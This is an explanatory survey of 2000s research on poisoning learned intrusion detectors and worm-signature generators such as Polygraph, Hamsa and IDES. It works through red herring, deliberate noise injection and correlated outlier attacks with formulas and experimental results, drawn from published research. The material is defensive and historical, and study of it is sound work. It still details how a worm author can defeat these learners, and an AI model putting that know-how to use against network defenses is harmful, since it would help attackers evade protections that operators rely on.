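# Poisoning attacks on intrusion and anomaly detectors before deep learning

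## How network defenses learned from traffic, and where an attacker could reach them

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for attacks. The usual kind compares traffic with a list of signatures, which are byte patterns that mark a connection as hostile. For a long time security experts wrote them by hand, but in the 2000s researchers built systems that learned from live traffic instead. They then found that anyone who could send traffic could also poison these systems, which means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it errs in a way the attacker wants.

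Some of these systems were signature generators, which automatically produce signatures from captured traffic. A good signature catches the attack it describes and flags little else. Other systems were anomaly detectors, which model normal activity and raise an alarm at departures from it. They can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but they also raise alarms over harmless activity that is new. The anomaly detectors included PAYL and Anagram, which modeled the bytes inside packets, and systems that applied principal component analysis to traffic volumes on backbone networks.

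Poisoning corrupts the data a detector learns from, whereas evasion disguises an attack so that an already trained detector misses it. A spammer who misspells the name of a drug is evading a filter, but if he sends thousands of messages full of ordinary business vocabulary so that the filter learns to treat that vocabulary as spam, he is poisoning it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues made the same distinction in the taxonomy they proposed in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), calling attacks on training "causative" and attacks on a finished model "exploratory".

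### Why signatures had to come faster

A worm is a program that spreads itself from machine to machine over a network. Experts typically had a signature ready hours or days after a new worm appeared, as Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph* (2005), noted. A fast worm could take over every vulnerable host in a few hours or even a few minutes, according to Li, Sanghi and colleagues, in *Hamsa* (2006). The first automatic generators, among them Honeycomb, EarlyBird and Autograph, tried to close that gap by searching suspicious flows for one long byte string that they shared. (A flow is the traffic of one network connection, treated as one sample.)

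That works as long as every copy of the worm looks alike. A polymorphic worm changes its bytes with each copy, usually by encrypting its main code under a new key, so the copies may share no long string. Newsome and colleagues built Polygraph, a signature generator that relied on the bytes such a worm must keep in order to trigger the bug that lets it into a server. They surveyed more than fifteen vulnerabilities and found that nearly all of them required fixed content of this sort. One exploit of the Apache web server had to contain `GET`, `HTTP/1.1`, the header name `Host:` twice, and part of a memory address that diverts the server into the attacker's code.

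But each of these fragments is short or common. In a trace of 125,301 web flows from an Intel laboratory, the longest fixed string of the Apache exploit (the protocol version and a line ending) appeared in 92.5% of flows. The best single fragment, two bytes of the address, appeared in 0.008%, or about ten flows. About three flows contained all the fragments, and one contained them in the right order. So Polygraph learned combinations of fragments, and it had to work out from the traffic which ones to include.

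### The training pipeline, step by step

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), described a learning process that worm-signature generators share with trained spam filters. It begins with a monitor, typically between a local network and the Internet, that reassembles raw packets into flows. An outsider can send as many flows as he likes and choose all of their content, except for the part of a working exploit that the victim's software requires. He can also send chaff, which is traffic without an exploit, meant only to corrupt training.

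Next, an initial filter sorts the flows into probable attacks and ordinary traffic. The system still has to learn a second classifier because the initial filter is too slow or too crude to run on all traffic. A slow but accurate filter closely monitors the server as it runs and detects when incoming data hijacks the program. A crude one flags any host that opens too many connections or has scanned the network for open ports, or it flags everything that arrives at a honeypot, a decoy machine with no legitimate visitors.

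An outsider can largely choose how a crude filter labels his traffic. If he scans some ports and then sends harmless content, the filter labels that content as an attack. If he writes a worm that works from a prepared list of targets and never scans, the filter may label it as ordinary traffic. The slow filter prevents him from passing off harmless flows as attacks, because they don't hijack anything, but it doesn't limit what else he can write into a flow that does carry the worm.

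Flows that the filter marks as attacks go into the suspicious pool. Besides worm samples, this pool may contain ordinary flows marked by mistake, known as noise, and samples of several different worms. An attacker can tamper with the pool by adding conspicuous strings that the worm doesn't need to real worm samples, or by sending decoy flows crafted so that the filter marks them as attacks.

The remaining flows form the innocuous pool, which the learner uses to estimate how common a byte string is in ordinary traffic. Before releasing a worm, an attacker can work out which signature the system would produce for it, then send harmless flows that match that signature. If those flows reach the innocuous pool, the correct signature seems to have a high false positive rate (the share of harmless samples wrongly flagged as attacks), and the system may discard it. Newsome and colleagues suggested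 drawing the pool from traffic about a month old, which forces the attacker to wait. Li and colleagues preferred to pick the collection periods partly at random. One drawback of an old pool is that it may lack content that has since become common.

An outside attacker cannot change the learner, the code that turns the two pools into a classifier, but he can run a published algorithm on his own machine to test his worm. Proofs that a learning algorithm converges quickly tend to assume that examples arrive at random or that a helpful teacher picks them. In network defense, an attacker can supply examples, which Newsome and colleagues called learning from a "malicious teacher".

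Once the classifier is filtering live traffic, the outside attacker can try to evade it by sending new variants of his attack. He may also benefit if it blocks legitimate traffic, since that causes damage too; Autograph was vulnerable to this. The system then retrains as new samples arrive. *Paragraph* assumes, in the defender's favor, that a system that has learned from ten attack samples and then collects ten more will learn from all twenty. If it used only the latest ten, an attacker could keep changing his worm's incidental features and the learner might never settle on a correct classifier. An anomaly detector that updates its model continually never finishes training, so the attacker can keep trying to influence it.

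### How Polygraph and Hamsa chose a signature

Polygraph uses tokens, which are contiguous byte strings, as features. In the experiments, a token had to be at least two bytes long and occur in at least three suspicious flows. An invented example with four tokens illustrates the algorithms. Suppose a worm needs `GET`, `Host:` and a piece of a memory address, written here as `ret`, in that order. The suspicious pool holds four copies of the worm, two of which also contain the string `zip`. It also holds one download request, put there by mistake, that contains `GET`, `Host:` and `zip`. The innocuous pool holds 100 flows.

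| Token | Innocuous flows containing it (of 100) | Suspicious flows containing it (of 5) | Bayes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET` | 90 | 5 | 0.11 |
| `Host:` | 80 | 5 | 0.22 |
| `zip` | 10 | 3 | 1.79 |
| `ret` | 1 | 4 | 4.38 |

Suppose also that every innocuous flow containing `Host:` contains `GET`, and that the ten flows containing `zip` contain both. Suppose the single flow containing `ret` also contains both, with `ret` before `Host:`, but does not contain `zip`.

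A conjunction signature is the set of tokens that occur in every sample, and a flow matches if it contains all of them in any order. From the four worm copies alone, the learner would get `GET`, `Host:` and `ret`, which together match one innocuous flow in 100. A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order, so it matches none. To find the order, Polygraph aligns two samples at a time, adding one point for each matching byte and subtracting 0.8 for each gap. This favors unbroken strings, since three adjacent matching bytes score 3, while four separated by three gaps score only 1.6.

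The misfiled download request ruins both signatures if they must match all five flows, because `ret` drops out and the remaining tokens match 80 innocuous flows. Polygraph avoids this with hierarchical clustering. Each flow starts as its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, the program computes the signature they would produce if merged and tests it on the innocuous pool. It then merges the pair whose signature has the fewest false positives. In the example, the two copies with `zip` merge first, because no innocuous flow contains all four tokens, and the other two copies then join them. Adding the download request would raise false positives to 80%, so merging stops. Polygraph discards clusters of fewer than three flows, including the one that contains only the download request.

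Bayes signatures need no clustering. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of its share of the suspicious pool divided by its share of the innocuous pool:

score = ln(*t* / *s*)

The score for `ret` is ln(0.8 / 0.01), or 4.38. A flow's total is the sum of its tokens' scores, on the simplifying assumption that tokens occur independently. Polygraph then picks the threshold that catches as many suspicious flows as possible without exceeding a set false positive rate on the innocuous pool. A worm copy without `zip` totals 4.71 and the download request 2.12, so with a permitted rate of 1% any threshold between the two works. `zip` scores 1.79 even though the worm doesn't need it. In the real signature for the Apache exploit, the two address bytes scored 3.15, the other five tokens together came to about 0.12, and the threshold was 1.99, so the address bytes alone determined whether a flow matched.

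Newsome and colleagues tested how these methods coped with noise by mixing five worm flows with up to 50 ordinary ones. Conjunction and subsequence signatures with clustering caught every worm sample even when noise made up 91% of the pool, though the highest noise levels also produced some spurious signatures. Bayes signatures worked with up to 80% noise but missed every worm sample above that level, because Polygraph used a token for them only if it occurred in at least a fifth of the suspicious pool. These are good results, but the noise was drawn at random from ordinary traffic rather than designed to do harm.

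Li and colleagues constructed a case in which deliberately designed traffic defeats the clustering with 1% noise. The worm needs three tokens. Its author writes three variants and pads each with four more tokens, all as common in ordinary traffic as the three it needs. The suspicious pool holds 99 copies of each variant and, for each variant, one ordinary flow that contains the same four padding tokens. Four such tokens together are rarer than three, so merging a variant with its matching ordinary flow scores better than merging two variants. The clustering ends with three signatures made of padding, none of which contains the tokens the worm needs.

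Hamsa, their own signature generator, drops clustering and builds a signature one token at a time. Each round sets a limit on the signature's false positive rate. Among the tokens that keep the rate under that limit, Hamsa adds the one that leaves the most suspicious flows matched. The limits tighten from round to round, and one set in the paper is 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. Hamsa stops once the false positive rate falls below a final target. In the invented example, only `zip` and `ret` pass the 20% limit. `ret` matches four suspicious flows and `zip` matches three, so Hamsa adds `ret`, and with a target of 2% it stops there. A refining step then adds the other tokens that all four matched flows share, which restores `GET` and `Host:`. Li and colleagues reported that Hamsa ran tens to hundreds of times faster than Polygraph.

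It also came with a proof. Let *α* be the share of the suspicious pool that really is worm traffic and *σ* the sum of the limits. If the worm's required tokens are rare enough to meet the limits, the false negative rate (the share of attack samples that go undetected) is at most

*σ*(1 − *α*) / *α*

whatever the attacker writes into the rest of the worm. With the limits above, *σ* is 0.35, and the bound is 3.9% at 10% noise and 8.75% at 20%. The guarantee has conditions, however. The noise must have the same mix of tokens as ordinary traffic, and the attacker must not be able to change how often tokens occur in the innocuous pool. Someone who can send traffic may be able to violate both, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that a recently published attack could inject arbitrary amounts of noise.

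### The warning from 1988

In the 1980s SRI International, a research institute in California, built an anomaly detector called IDES that followed a model Dorothy Denning published in 1987. The paper *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a prototype that kept a statistical profile of each user of a shared computer. The profile's 25 measures included session length, commands used, errors made and hours of activity. The program raised an alarm when a session was too far from the profile's averages, given how much the measures usually varied and how they varied together.

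IDES updated its profiles every day by multiplying the weight of old data by 0.9862 and adding the new day's activity, which gave the data a half-life of 50 days. For a user with a steady workload, 50 days of new habits would supply half the weight of the profile. Sessions that had set off an alarm went into the profile too, since many alarms would be false. An administrator who later confirmed an intrusion could restore an earlier profile.

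Lunt and colleagues warned of insiders who "slowly vary their behavior over time" until the profile accepts a pattern in which they can safely mount an attack. Restoring a profile is little help against this, because a patient insider may never set off the alarm that would prompt anyone to do it. They proposed tracking how fast and in which direction a user's profile moved, and whether the range of behavior it counted as normal was widening, and said such measures were under development. They also planned to add fixed rules that gradual retraining could not change, such as an alarm after more than three failed logins within five minutes. Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues (1992) still described daily profile updates in *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)*, when one version of the prototype was running at SRI and another at the FBI.

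### How real the targets were

Most of the systems that researchers later poisoned were research prototypes. Newsome and colleagues wrote in 2006 that no automatic generator of worm signatures was yet in wide use. Li and colleagues knew of no polymorphic worms on the Internet, so they tested Hamsa on synthetic ones.

Learned anomaly detectors had much the same problem. Sommer and Paxson (2010) found a "striking gap" between the amount of academic research on them and their use in real networks. They attributed this mainly to the task. Machine learning is best at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen, but an anomaly detector has to find new things. Errors take up analysts' time, because someone must investigate each false alarm. An alarm shows that traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap. Ordinary traffic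 also varies enormously, and good test data is hard to get. Sommer and Paxson discussed adversaries as one problem among these, but the others would have kept detectors out of use even without poisoning attacks.

Spam filtering is the main exception. Learned filters were in wide use by 2006. They trained on the same two pools, strangers wrote much of the training data, and spammers had visibly adapted to them. The adaptation that Newsome and colleagues reported was evasion, in which spammers made their mail look more like legitimate mail. They argued from the algorithms that poisoning would work on such filters too, but they had not observed spammers doing it.

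## Red herring attacks: misleading features in correctly labeled worm samples

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues showed that a worm's author can mislead the learner even when a slow filter has kept every harmless flow out of the suspicious pool. They called this adversary "delusive", meaning that all his samples are correctly labeled but he chooses their content to deceive the learner. The term later appeared in work on deep learning, such as *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021).

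In a red herring attack, a worm's author adds unnecessary tokens to the copies that the learner trains on. The learner includes these tokens in its signature, so later copies that omit some of them evade detection. The obvious target is Polygraph's conjunction learner, whose signature contains every token that the worm samples have in common. It can't distinguish tokens that the exploit requires from tokens that the author added to every copy.

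### The randomized attack

The author draws up a list of *a* spurious tokens and programs the worm so that each new copy contains each token with probability *p*. Suppose the learner has collected *s* copies. A given token appears in all of them with probability p^s, so about a · p^s of the spurious tokens end up in the signature. A new copy matches only if it happens to contain every one of those, which has probability p raised to that number. The false negative rate is therefore

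F(s) = 1 − p^(a · p^s)

The tokens that the exploit requires don't enter into it, since every copy has them. (Strictly, the formula puts an average into an exponent, but this makes almost no difference for the values used here.)

If each worm copy includes each of 400 spurious tokens with probability *p* = 0.995, a token has a 60.6% chance of appearing in all of 100 collected copies. About 242 of the 400 tokens therefore get into the signature. A new copy contains all 242 only 29.7% of the time, so the signature misses about 70% of new copies, even though it matches every copy in the training pool. Fewer spurious tokens survive as more copies come in. After 500 copies, about 33 are left and the false negative rate is down to 15%.

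The choice of *p* involves a trade-off. If it is high, more spurious tokens get into the signature, but new copies are also more likely to contain them. To find the best value, take the logarithm of the chance that a new copy matches, which is a · p^s · ln p, and set its derivative to zero. That gives ln p = −1/s, or

p = e^(−1/s)

The best *p* is about 0.905 for 10 copies and 0.995 for 200. (*Paragraph* gives 0.999 for 500 copies, but the formula gives 0.998.) So the worm author has to decide in advance how long to hold the learner off. With the best *p*, the false negative rate is 1 − e^(−a/(e · s)), which depends only on the ratio of spurious tokens to samples. Keeping the same rate after twice as many samples therefore requires twice as many tokens.

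An attacker can easily add many tokens, however. Newsome and colleagues took a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server that needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer. They replaced the padding with 400 two-byte tokens, which did not lengthen the worm. Each token was a fixed value with probability *p* and random otherwise, and random bytes stood in for the worm's encrypted code. They trained Polygraph on these samples and tested each signature on 1,000 new ones. The false negative rates matched the formula for both values of *p* they tried, 0.9 and 0.995. An attacker who wanted more tokens could add extra HTTP headers and fill them with tokens.

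### Dropping one token at a time

In the dropped variant, every copy of the worm initially contains all *a* spurious tokens, so the signature requires all of them. Once the signature is in use, the worm stops including one token. The signature then catches nothing until the learner collects a copy without that token and issues an update. The worm then drops another token. If the learner updates after every sample, the false negative rate stays at 100% until the learner has collected *a* samples, then falls to zero.

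With 400 spurious tokens, the formulas give these false negative rates:

| Copies collected | Randomized, p = 0.900 | Randomized, p = 0.995 | Randomized, p = 0.999 | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% | 33% | 100% |
| 50 | 20% | 79% | 32% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 52% | 28% | 100% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 15% | 22% | 0% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 0% |

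The dropped variant does far more damage while it lasts, but it is harder to carry out because the attacker has to learn when a new signature is in use and get the worm to respond. The timing need not be exact, since dropping a token too early only wastes that token and dropping it late does the attack little harm. The randomized variant requires no information about the defense, so the attacker can write the list and the probability into the worm once and release it.

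### How far such a worm would spread

How much a false negative rate of 70% matters depends on how many machines the worm infects before a good signature exists. Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm that scans the Internet's 2^32 addresses at random, looking for one million vulnerable hosts. The learner monitors 1,000 addresses. Each time the worm scans one of them, the learner gets a correctly labeled sample and instantly sends an updated signature to every host.

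On average the worm makes about 4.3 million scans between one sample and the next. Let *L* be the number of monitored addresses, *N* the number of addresses in all, and U(s) the expected number of vulnerable hosts that are still uninfected after *s* samples. Then

U(s) = U(s−1) · (1 − F(s−1)/N)^(N/L)

The last factor is the chance that an uninfected host escapes the worm between two samples. When the signature catches nothing, that chance is about 99.9%, so the worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining hosts while the defender waits for each further sample. The worm's speed doesn't affect this chance, because a faster worm also delivers samples faster.

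Under the model's assumptions, the learner needs five samples to find the right signature when there are no spurious tokens. By then the worm has infected 4,990 hosts, or 0.499% of the total (misprinted once in the paper as ".0499%"). With 400 spurious tokens, the dropped variant reaches 330,000 hosts. The randomized variant with *p* = 0.999 reaches 305,000 but takes many more samples to do so. By the same formula, it has infected only about 11% of hosts after 400 samples. With lower values of *p*, the worm infects fewer hosts in the long run, about 23% for *p* = 0.995 and 4% for *p* = 0.9.

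Most of the assumptions favor the defender. No real system could update every host instantly, and any delay particularly helps the dropped variant, because the worm makes its next change only after the update is out. If each update took one minute, 400 tokens would give the worm more than six and a half hours to spread unhindered. The worm in the model also scans inefficiently, choosing addresses at random. A coordinated worm could scan each address only once and leave the addresses most likely to be monitored until last.

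The dropped variant does benefit from one assumption in the model, that all copies of the worm drop the same token as soon as an update appears. The result also depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the formula gives about 39,000 infections for the dropped variant, still eight times the number in the original setup without the trick. The worm's author could restore the damage with 4,000 tokens, or 8,000 bytes.

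### Why clustering fails and the Bayes learner holds up

Polygraph's clustering doesn't help against red herrings. It separates worm samples from noise to guard against signatures that are too general, but red herrings make signatures too specific. Suppose one cluster of worm samples shares the required tokens plus spurious tokens 1, 2 and 3, and another shares the required tokens plus 2, 3 and 4. If Polygraph merges the clusters, the signature requires the required tokens plus 2 and 3. If it keeps them apart, it produces two signatures, and a flow must match at least one, so it needs the required tokens, 2, 3, and either 1 or 4. Keeping the clusters apart can therefore only make matching more restrictive, which worsens the problem.

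The Bayes learner resists both variants because its threshold depends on false positives in the innocuous pool. Spurious tokens raise the scores of worm samples, but if they never occur in ordinary traffic, they don't affect the innocuous pool's scores, so the threshold does not change.

In the real Apache signature described earlier, the required tokens added up to about 3.27 and the threshold was 1.99. Suppose the worm's author adds ten spurious tokens worth 5 points each, so that every sample scores about 53.27. To minimize false alarms, a designer might set the threshold just below that score, which would still catch every sample in the pool. The worm could then escape by dropping one spurious token. Under Polygraph's rule, the threshold stays at 1.99, and the worm still scores about 3.27 after dropping all ten. Newsome and colleagues wrote that the rule was designed with such variants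 in mind. The rule depends on the spurious tokens being absent from ordinary traffic. The same researchers' correlated outlier attack defeats the Bayes learner by using tokens that do occur there.

### Hamsa's partial resistance

Hamsa also builds conjunction signatures, but it did much better. With 400 spurious tokens, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, Newsome and colleagues reported 5% false negatives for Hamsa, against 70% for Polygraph. They attributed the difference to Hamsa adding tokens only until the signature's false positive rate is low enough, whereas Polygraph's signature includes all of the roughly 242 spurious tokens that the samples share. Each spurious token is missing from only 0.5% of new copies, so a signature with ten of them would miss about 5% of copies.

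This explanation leaves out Hamsa's refining step, which adds back any other tokens the matched flows share. If it ran on these 100 samples, it would put the 242 spurious tokens back and the false negative rate would return to about 70%. The 5% figure therefore probably describes Hamsa without refinement, though Newsome and colleagues did not say so. Refinement lowers false positives without losing any flows in the suspicious pool, as intended, but the refined signature can miss worm copies that arrive later.

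Hamsa's proof has the same gap, because its bound on false negatives covers only the worm samples already in the pool. Li and colleagues had found the problem by accident when they tested Hamsa on worms made with CLET, a tool that disguises exploits partly by padding them with English words. The letters `ER` happened to appear in 95% of the copies. With small pools of 10 to 50 samples, Hamsa sometimes made `ER` part of the signature, which then matched all the training samples but missed 5% of new ones. They recommended using about 100 samples. That works for this kind of coincidence, since the chance that 100 copies all contain such a token is only 0.6%, but it does little against a worm author who uses hundreds of tokens and sets *p* based on the pool's size.

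The dropped variant is harder to use on Hamsa. When many tokens are equally common in the suspicious pool, the worm's author may not be able to predict which ones Hamsa will pick, and so which to drop. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that he could make the order predictable if he can also place decoy flows in the pool. He includes some spurious tokens in more decoys than others, so that Hamsa picks the most common first. With *n* decoys he can force up to *n* rounds of learning.

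Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues argued in *LISABETH* (2008) that red herrings are less dangerous than they look. If several attackers send worm samples without coordinating, each with their own spurious tokens, the required tokens will be the most common ones in the pool and Hamsa will choose them first. This is true, but a worm's author can give every copy the same list of spurious tokens, and in the randomized variant the copies need no further coordination. The objection is stronger against the dropped variant, where copies on thousands of machines have to change at the same time.

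Cavallaro and colleagues also proposed a filter that passes on only a few flows from each source address, so that a single infected machine can't supply most of the training data. They expected it to stop the dropped variant when only one copy of the worm is attacking a network. But a worm that has already spread widely would reach the learner from many addresses. They also switched the filter off when they tested their system against poisoning.

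Hamsa builds one signature greedily, but their signature generator, Lisabeth, considers many combinations of tokens in parallel and keeps each one as soon as its false positive rate is acceptable. It can produce several short signatures for the same worm, and in their tests at least one always consisted only of required tokens. Such a signature is useful against red herrings because a worm can't drop a required token. The tests, however, used a different attack, which combined worm samples with decoy flows that contained only the spurious tokens. With 20 such tokens, Hamsa produced a signature made up entirely of them and missed every later copy of the worm.

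### A worm that needs no unusual bytes

All of these attacks leave the required tokens in place and surround them with distractions. In *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues (2007) studied exploits that have no distinctive tokens. These exploits also produced red herrings, though this isn't poisoning because nobody tampers with the training data.

Their example was a real bug in libpng, a widely used library for reading PNG images. Some PNG files must contain a color palette, and a section with transparency data may follow it. If a file left out the palette, the library skipped a length check and copied transparency data of any length into a fixed-size buffer, which let an attacker take over the program. The distinguishing feature of the attack is therefore a missing string. Polygraph and Hamsa take their tokens from attack flows, where that string doesn't occur,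 and their conjunction signatures can only list strings that must be present.

The exploit also needs a memory address that diverts the program into the attacker's code, but many addresses work. Van Gundy and colleagues generated 3,937 working variants that used one method and found 35 usable addresses for another. The first two bytes that the 3,937 variants had in common would make a poor signature, because they also occurred by chance in about 63% of harmless image downloads. Image files are compressed, so almost any pair of bytes is likely to occur somewhere in them.

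The innocuous pool contained more than 147,000 PNG images, and each training run used 5 to 200 worm samples. The median false negative rate for conjunction, token-subsequence and Hamsa signatures was 100%. The best signature of these kinds still missed 82.7% of worm copies, and the best Bayes signature missed 63.11%. Trying 300 combinations of settings for Hamsa brought no improvement. Polygraph was too slow to repeat this test.

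Many of the misses came from timestamps. Web servers put the current time in a header of each response, and the innocuous pool has to be older than the outbreak. A timestamp from the day of the outbreak therefore appears in the worm samples but not in the innocuous pool, which makes it look like an excellent token. One signature required a `Date` header beginning `Mon, 19 Mar 2007 21:1`, so it could only match copies sent within the same ten minutes. For the other version of the exploit, the timestamps limited signatures to a single minute. Using an even older innocuous pool does not remove these tokens, which Van Gundy and colleagues called "inherent red herrings".

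The timestamps also misled the Bayes learner. In its best signature, two pieces of the `Date` header scored 7.79 and 8.28, against a threshold of 3.49, and every other token scored below 1. The Bayes learner can tolerate a dropped red herring only if the required tokens are rare enough to reach the threshold without it, and here they weren't. Hamsa's refining step also made some signatures worse. They initially contained very little of the timestamp and would have matched more copies of the worm, but refinement added as much of the timestamp as the samples shared.

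The experiment used synthetic worms that exploited a single bug, so it doesn't show how common such bugs are. Most of the vulnerabilities surveyed for Polygraph did require fixed content. The researchers also made the learners' task harder by varying the addresses so that no two-byte prefix stood out, though a worm's author could do the same.

### Finding out which bytes matter

Red herrings work because these learners evaluate a token only by how often it occurs. One of the two solutions Newsome and colleagues saw was to keep comparing bytes but use a learner with a proven limit on its mistakes, such as Winnow. However, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that, under common assumptions, every learner of this general kind must make at least a certain number of mistakes.

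The other was to run the vulnerable program, watch the exploit take it over, and trace which parts of the input were responsible. Padding and timestamps don't affect whether the exploit succeeds, so this analysis would ignore them. It can also produce conditions that no list of tokens can express, such as a minimum length for a field. ShieldGen, a 2007 system, also altered a captured exploit to see which versions still worked. Van Gundy and colleagues thought it could probably handle the libpng bug, since it had a rule for overflows and its tests would show that the exploit succeeded only when the transparency data was longer than 256 bytes. They doubted it would catch every exploit that works by omission, because it doesn't try all combinations.

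The drawback is that someone has to run a monitored copy of the vulnerable software, whereas Polygraph and Hamsa could run at a network gateway and protect any program behind it, including programs the operator didn't know were there.

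## Noise injection: making worm traffic and ordinary traffic inseparable

Red herrings work even when the suspicious pool contains only real worm samples. When the initial filter is crude, an attacker can also add samples that aren't worms. In tests by Newsome and colleagues, Polygraph withstood at least 80% random noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) then showed that 50% noise was often enough to defeat Polygraph if the noise was designed to mislead it.

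Learners can easily tolerate random noise because it resembles the innocuous pool. If 12% of ordinary requests contain a certain string, so do about 12% of the ordinary requests that a filter misclassifies as attacks. The Bayes learner compares these two rates, so the string gets no positive score. Clustering is also unlikely to merge a misclassified request with a worm copy, because the two share only strings that are common everywhere. An attacker who writes the noise can put the same string into all of it, or give one noise flow a rare string that also occurs in one worm copy.

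### Getting decoys into the suspicious pool

In Perdisci and colleagues' attack, the worm sends each target machine both a copy of itself and a decoy flow. The decoy resembles the copy but lacks the bytes that make the exploit work. Honeypots and port-scan filters select traffic by its destination or sender, so they record both flows. PAYL flags flows with an unusual mix of bytes. A decoy made mostly of the worm copy's bytes in a different order has nearly the same mix, so PAYL will probably flag both or neither.

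A double honeynet is a stricter filter. Its first layer consists of real machines, and the honeynet records only the traffic they send after a worm infects them. The decoy that arrives with the worm infects nothing, so it never reaches the pool. But the infected machine then sends out new copies of the worm, each with a new decoy. The second layer records them all, because the filter confirms only that the machine is infected, not that every flow it sends is an attack.

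### Pairing each worm copy with its decoy

At each step, Polygraph's clustering merges the two clusters whose shared tokens match the fewest innocuous flows. The attack exploits this rule by putting the same few random strings in each worm copy and its decoy, with different strings for each pair.

Suppose the pool holds three worm copies and three decoys. Two worm copies share the tokens that the exploit requires, which matched 7 of the 100,459 innocuous flows in Perdisci and colleagues' data. A copy and its own decoy share the random strings, which match none. Any other pair shares little more than the standard parts of a web request, which match much ordinary traffic. The program therefore merges a copy with its decoy first, and the required tokens drop out of that cluster's signature because the decoy lacks them. The cluster can't grow, since adding a third flow would remove the random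 strings too and leave only the standard parts. The program merges the other copies with their decoys in the same way, then stops. Merging the three worm copies would have produced a correct signature, but the program is greedy and never undoes a merge.

Polygraph discards clusters of fewer than three flows, so pairs like these yield no signature. If a worm copy sends several decoys that share its random strings, the cluster may be large enough to yield a signature, but that signature won't match the next copy, which has different strings.

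The random strings only have to be rarer than the required tokens. In a simplified model where each byte of a signature independently has probability *p* of appearing in an ordinary flow, a signature with *b* bytes has a false positive rate of p^b, so the longer signature has the lower rate and is selected. In the experiments, each pair shared two random strings of five bytes, while the exploit had only two distinctive bytes.

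The attack can still fail if two worm copies full of random bytes happen to share an extra two-byte string. The required tokens plus that string may match no innocuous flows either, which makes the comparison a tie. Perdisci and colleagues assumed that Polygraph would then pick at random.

### Making ordinary traffic outscore the worm

The random strings don't affect the Bayes learner, because Polygraph ignores tokens found in less than a fifth of the suspicious pool and each string occurs in too few flows. An attacker could exploit this cutoff by sending five decoys with every copy of the worm, so that the worm's required tokens occur in only one flow in six. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two decoys per copy.

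They looked for strings that occur in 5% to 20% of ordinary flows. One was `shockwave-flash`, which appeared in 11.9% of the web requests in a sample. If every worm copy came with one decoy containing this string, half the suspicious pool would contain it and its score would be ln(0.5 / 0.119), or about 1.4. The exploit's two address bytes would score about 8.9, so a single string of this kind isn't enough.

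The decoys therefore contain overlapping pieces of the string, scattered through the flow. A string of *n* bytes has *n* − *m* + 1 pieces of length *m*, so the 15 bytes of `shockwave-flash` give seven pieces of nine bytes, from `shockwave` to `ave-flash`. Polygraph treats each piece as a separate token with its own score. The worm copies contain none of these pieces, but an ordinary request with the whole string contains all of them, and the learner adds up their scores as if they were independent evidence.

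Perdisci and colleagues published part of a signature that Polygraph learned from ten worm copies with two decoys each. The scores of the worm's own tokens add up to about 8.9, nearly all from the address bytes. The published part also contains eleven fragments of `shockwave-flash`, because Polygraph also picked up shorter strings where the pieces overlap, such as `ave-fla`. These fragments' scores add up to about 15.6, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm will also flag every ordinary request that contains `shockwave-flash`.

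### How often the attack worked

Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They used web requests from a large academic network as the innocuous pool and simulated a polymorphic worm based on the Apache exploit from the original Polygraph tests.

To test the Bayes learner, they put ten worm copies in the suspicious pool, each with one decoy containing pieces of `shockwave-flash` and `Firefox/0.10.1`. They then raised the signature's threshold in steps of 0.5. At 9.5 the signature caught every worm copy but also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool. Above 9.5 it missed every copy, so an operator could not stop the worm without also blocking more than one in nine ordinary requests.

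They then tried to defeat all three types of signature at once, using five worm copies and one or two decoys per copy. They ran one test 45 times and another, with different strings, 20 times. They counted a conjunction or token-subsequence signature as defeated if it didn't match the worm, and a Bayes signature as defeated if it caught the worm but flagged more than 1% of the innocuous pool.

| Signatures defeated | First test, 1 decoy | First test, 2 decoys | Second test, 1 decoy | Second test, 2 decoys |
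|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The last row matters most to a defender who runs all three learners, since one good signature is enough to stop the worm. Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise, or one decoy per worm copy, could prevent useful signatures "a majority of the times". That is true of most of the individual results, but one decoy per copy defeated all three signature types together in only 20 of 45 runs in one set and 4 of 20 in the other. Two decoys per copy, or 67% noise, defeated all three in most runs, which is still well below the 80% that Polygraph could withstand when the noise was random.

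One possible fix is to let each byte of a flow count toward only one token, so that overlapping pieces can't all score. Perdisci and colleagues thought the attack might still work with non-overlapping pieces from several strings, though it would probably cause far fewer false positives. They also considered filtering out flows that contain suitable strings. But they had found about 300 such strings in 5,000 web flows, and each string can be cut up in many ways. Filtering them all out might also remove tokens needed for a good signature. They found 87 more suitable strings in traffic of NetBIOS, a Windows networking protocol, so the attack isn't specific to the web.

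They also analyzed how the attack would affect Nemean, but did not test it. Nemean, a 2005 signature generator, groups connections by request type and byte mix before looking for common content. It would probably put the decoys in the worm's group, since they match the worm in both. The flows in that group would then have little in common, so the signature would be too general.

### The correlated outlier attack

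Newsome and colleagues independently found a similar attack on the Bayes learner that needs no decoys, so every sample in the suspicious pool can be a real worm copy. The attacker picks spurious tokens that tend to occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic, such as the parts of an uncommon type of request. Each worm copy contains a random selection of these tokens, while an ordinary request of that type contains them all and can therefore score higher than the worm.

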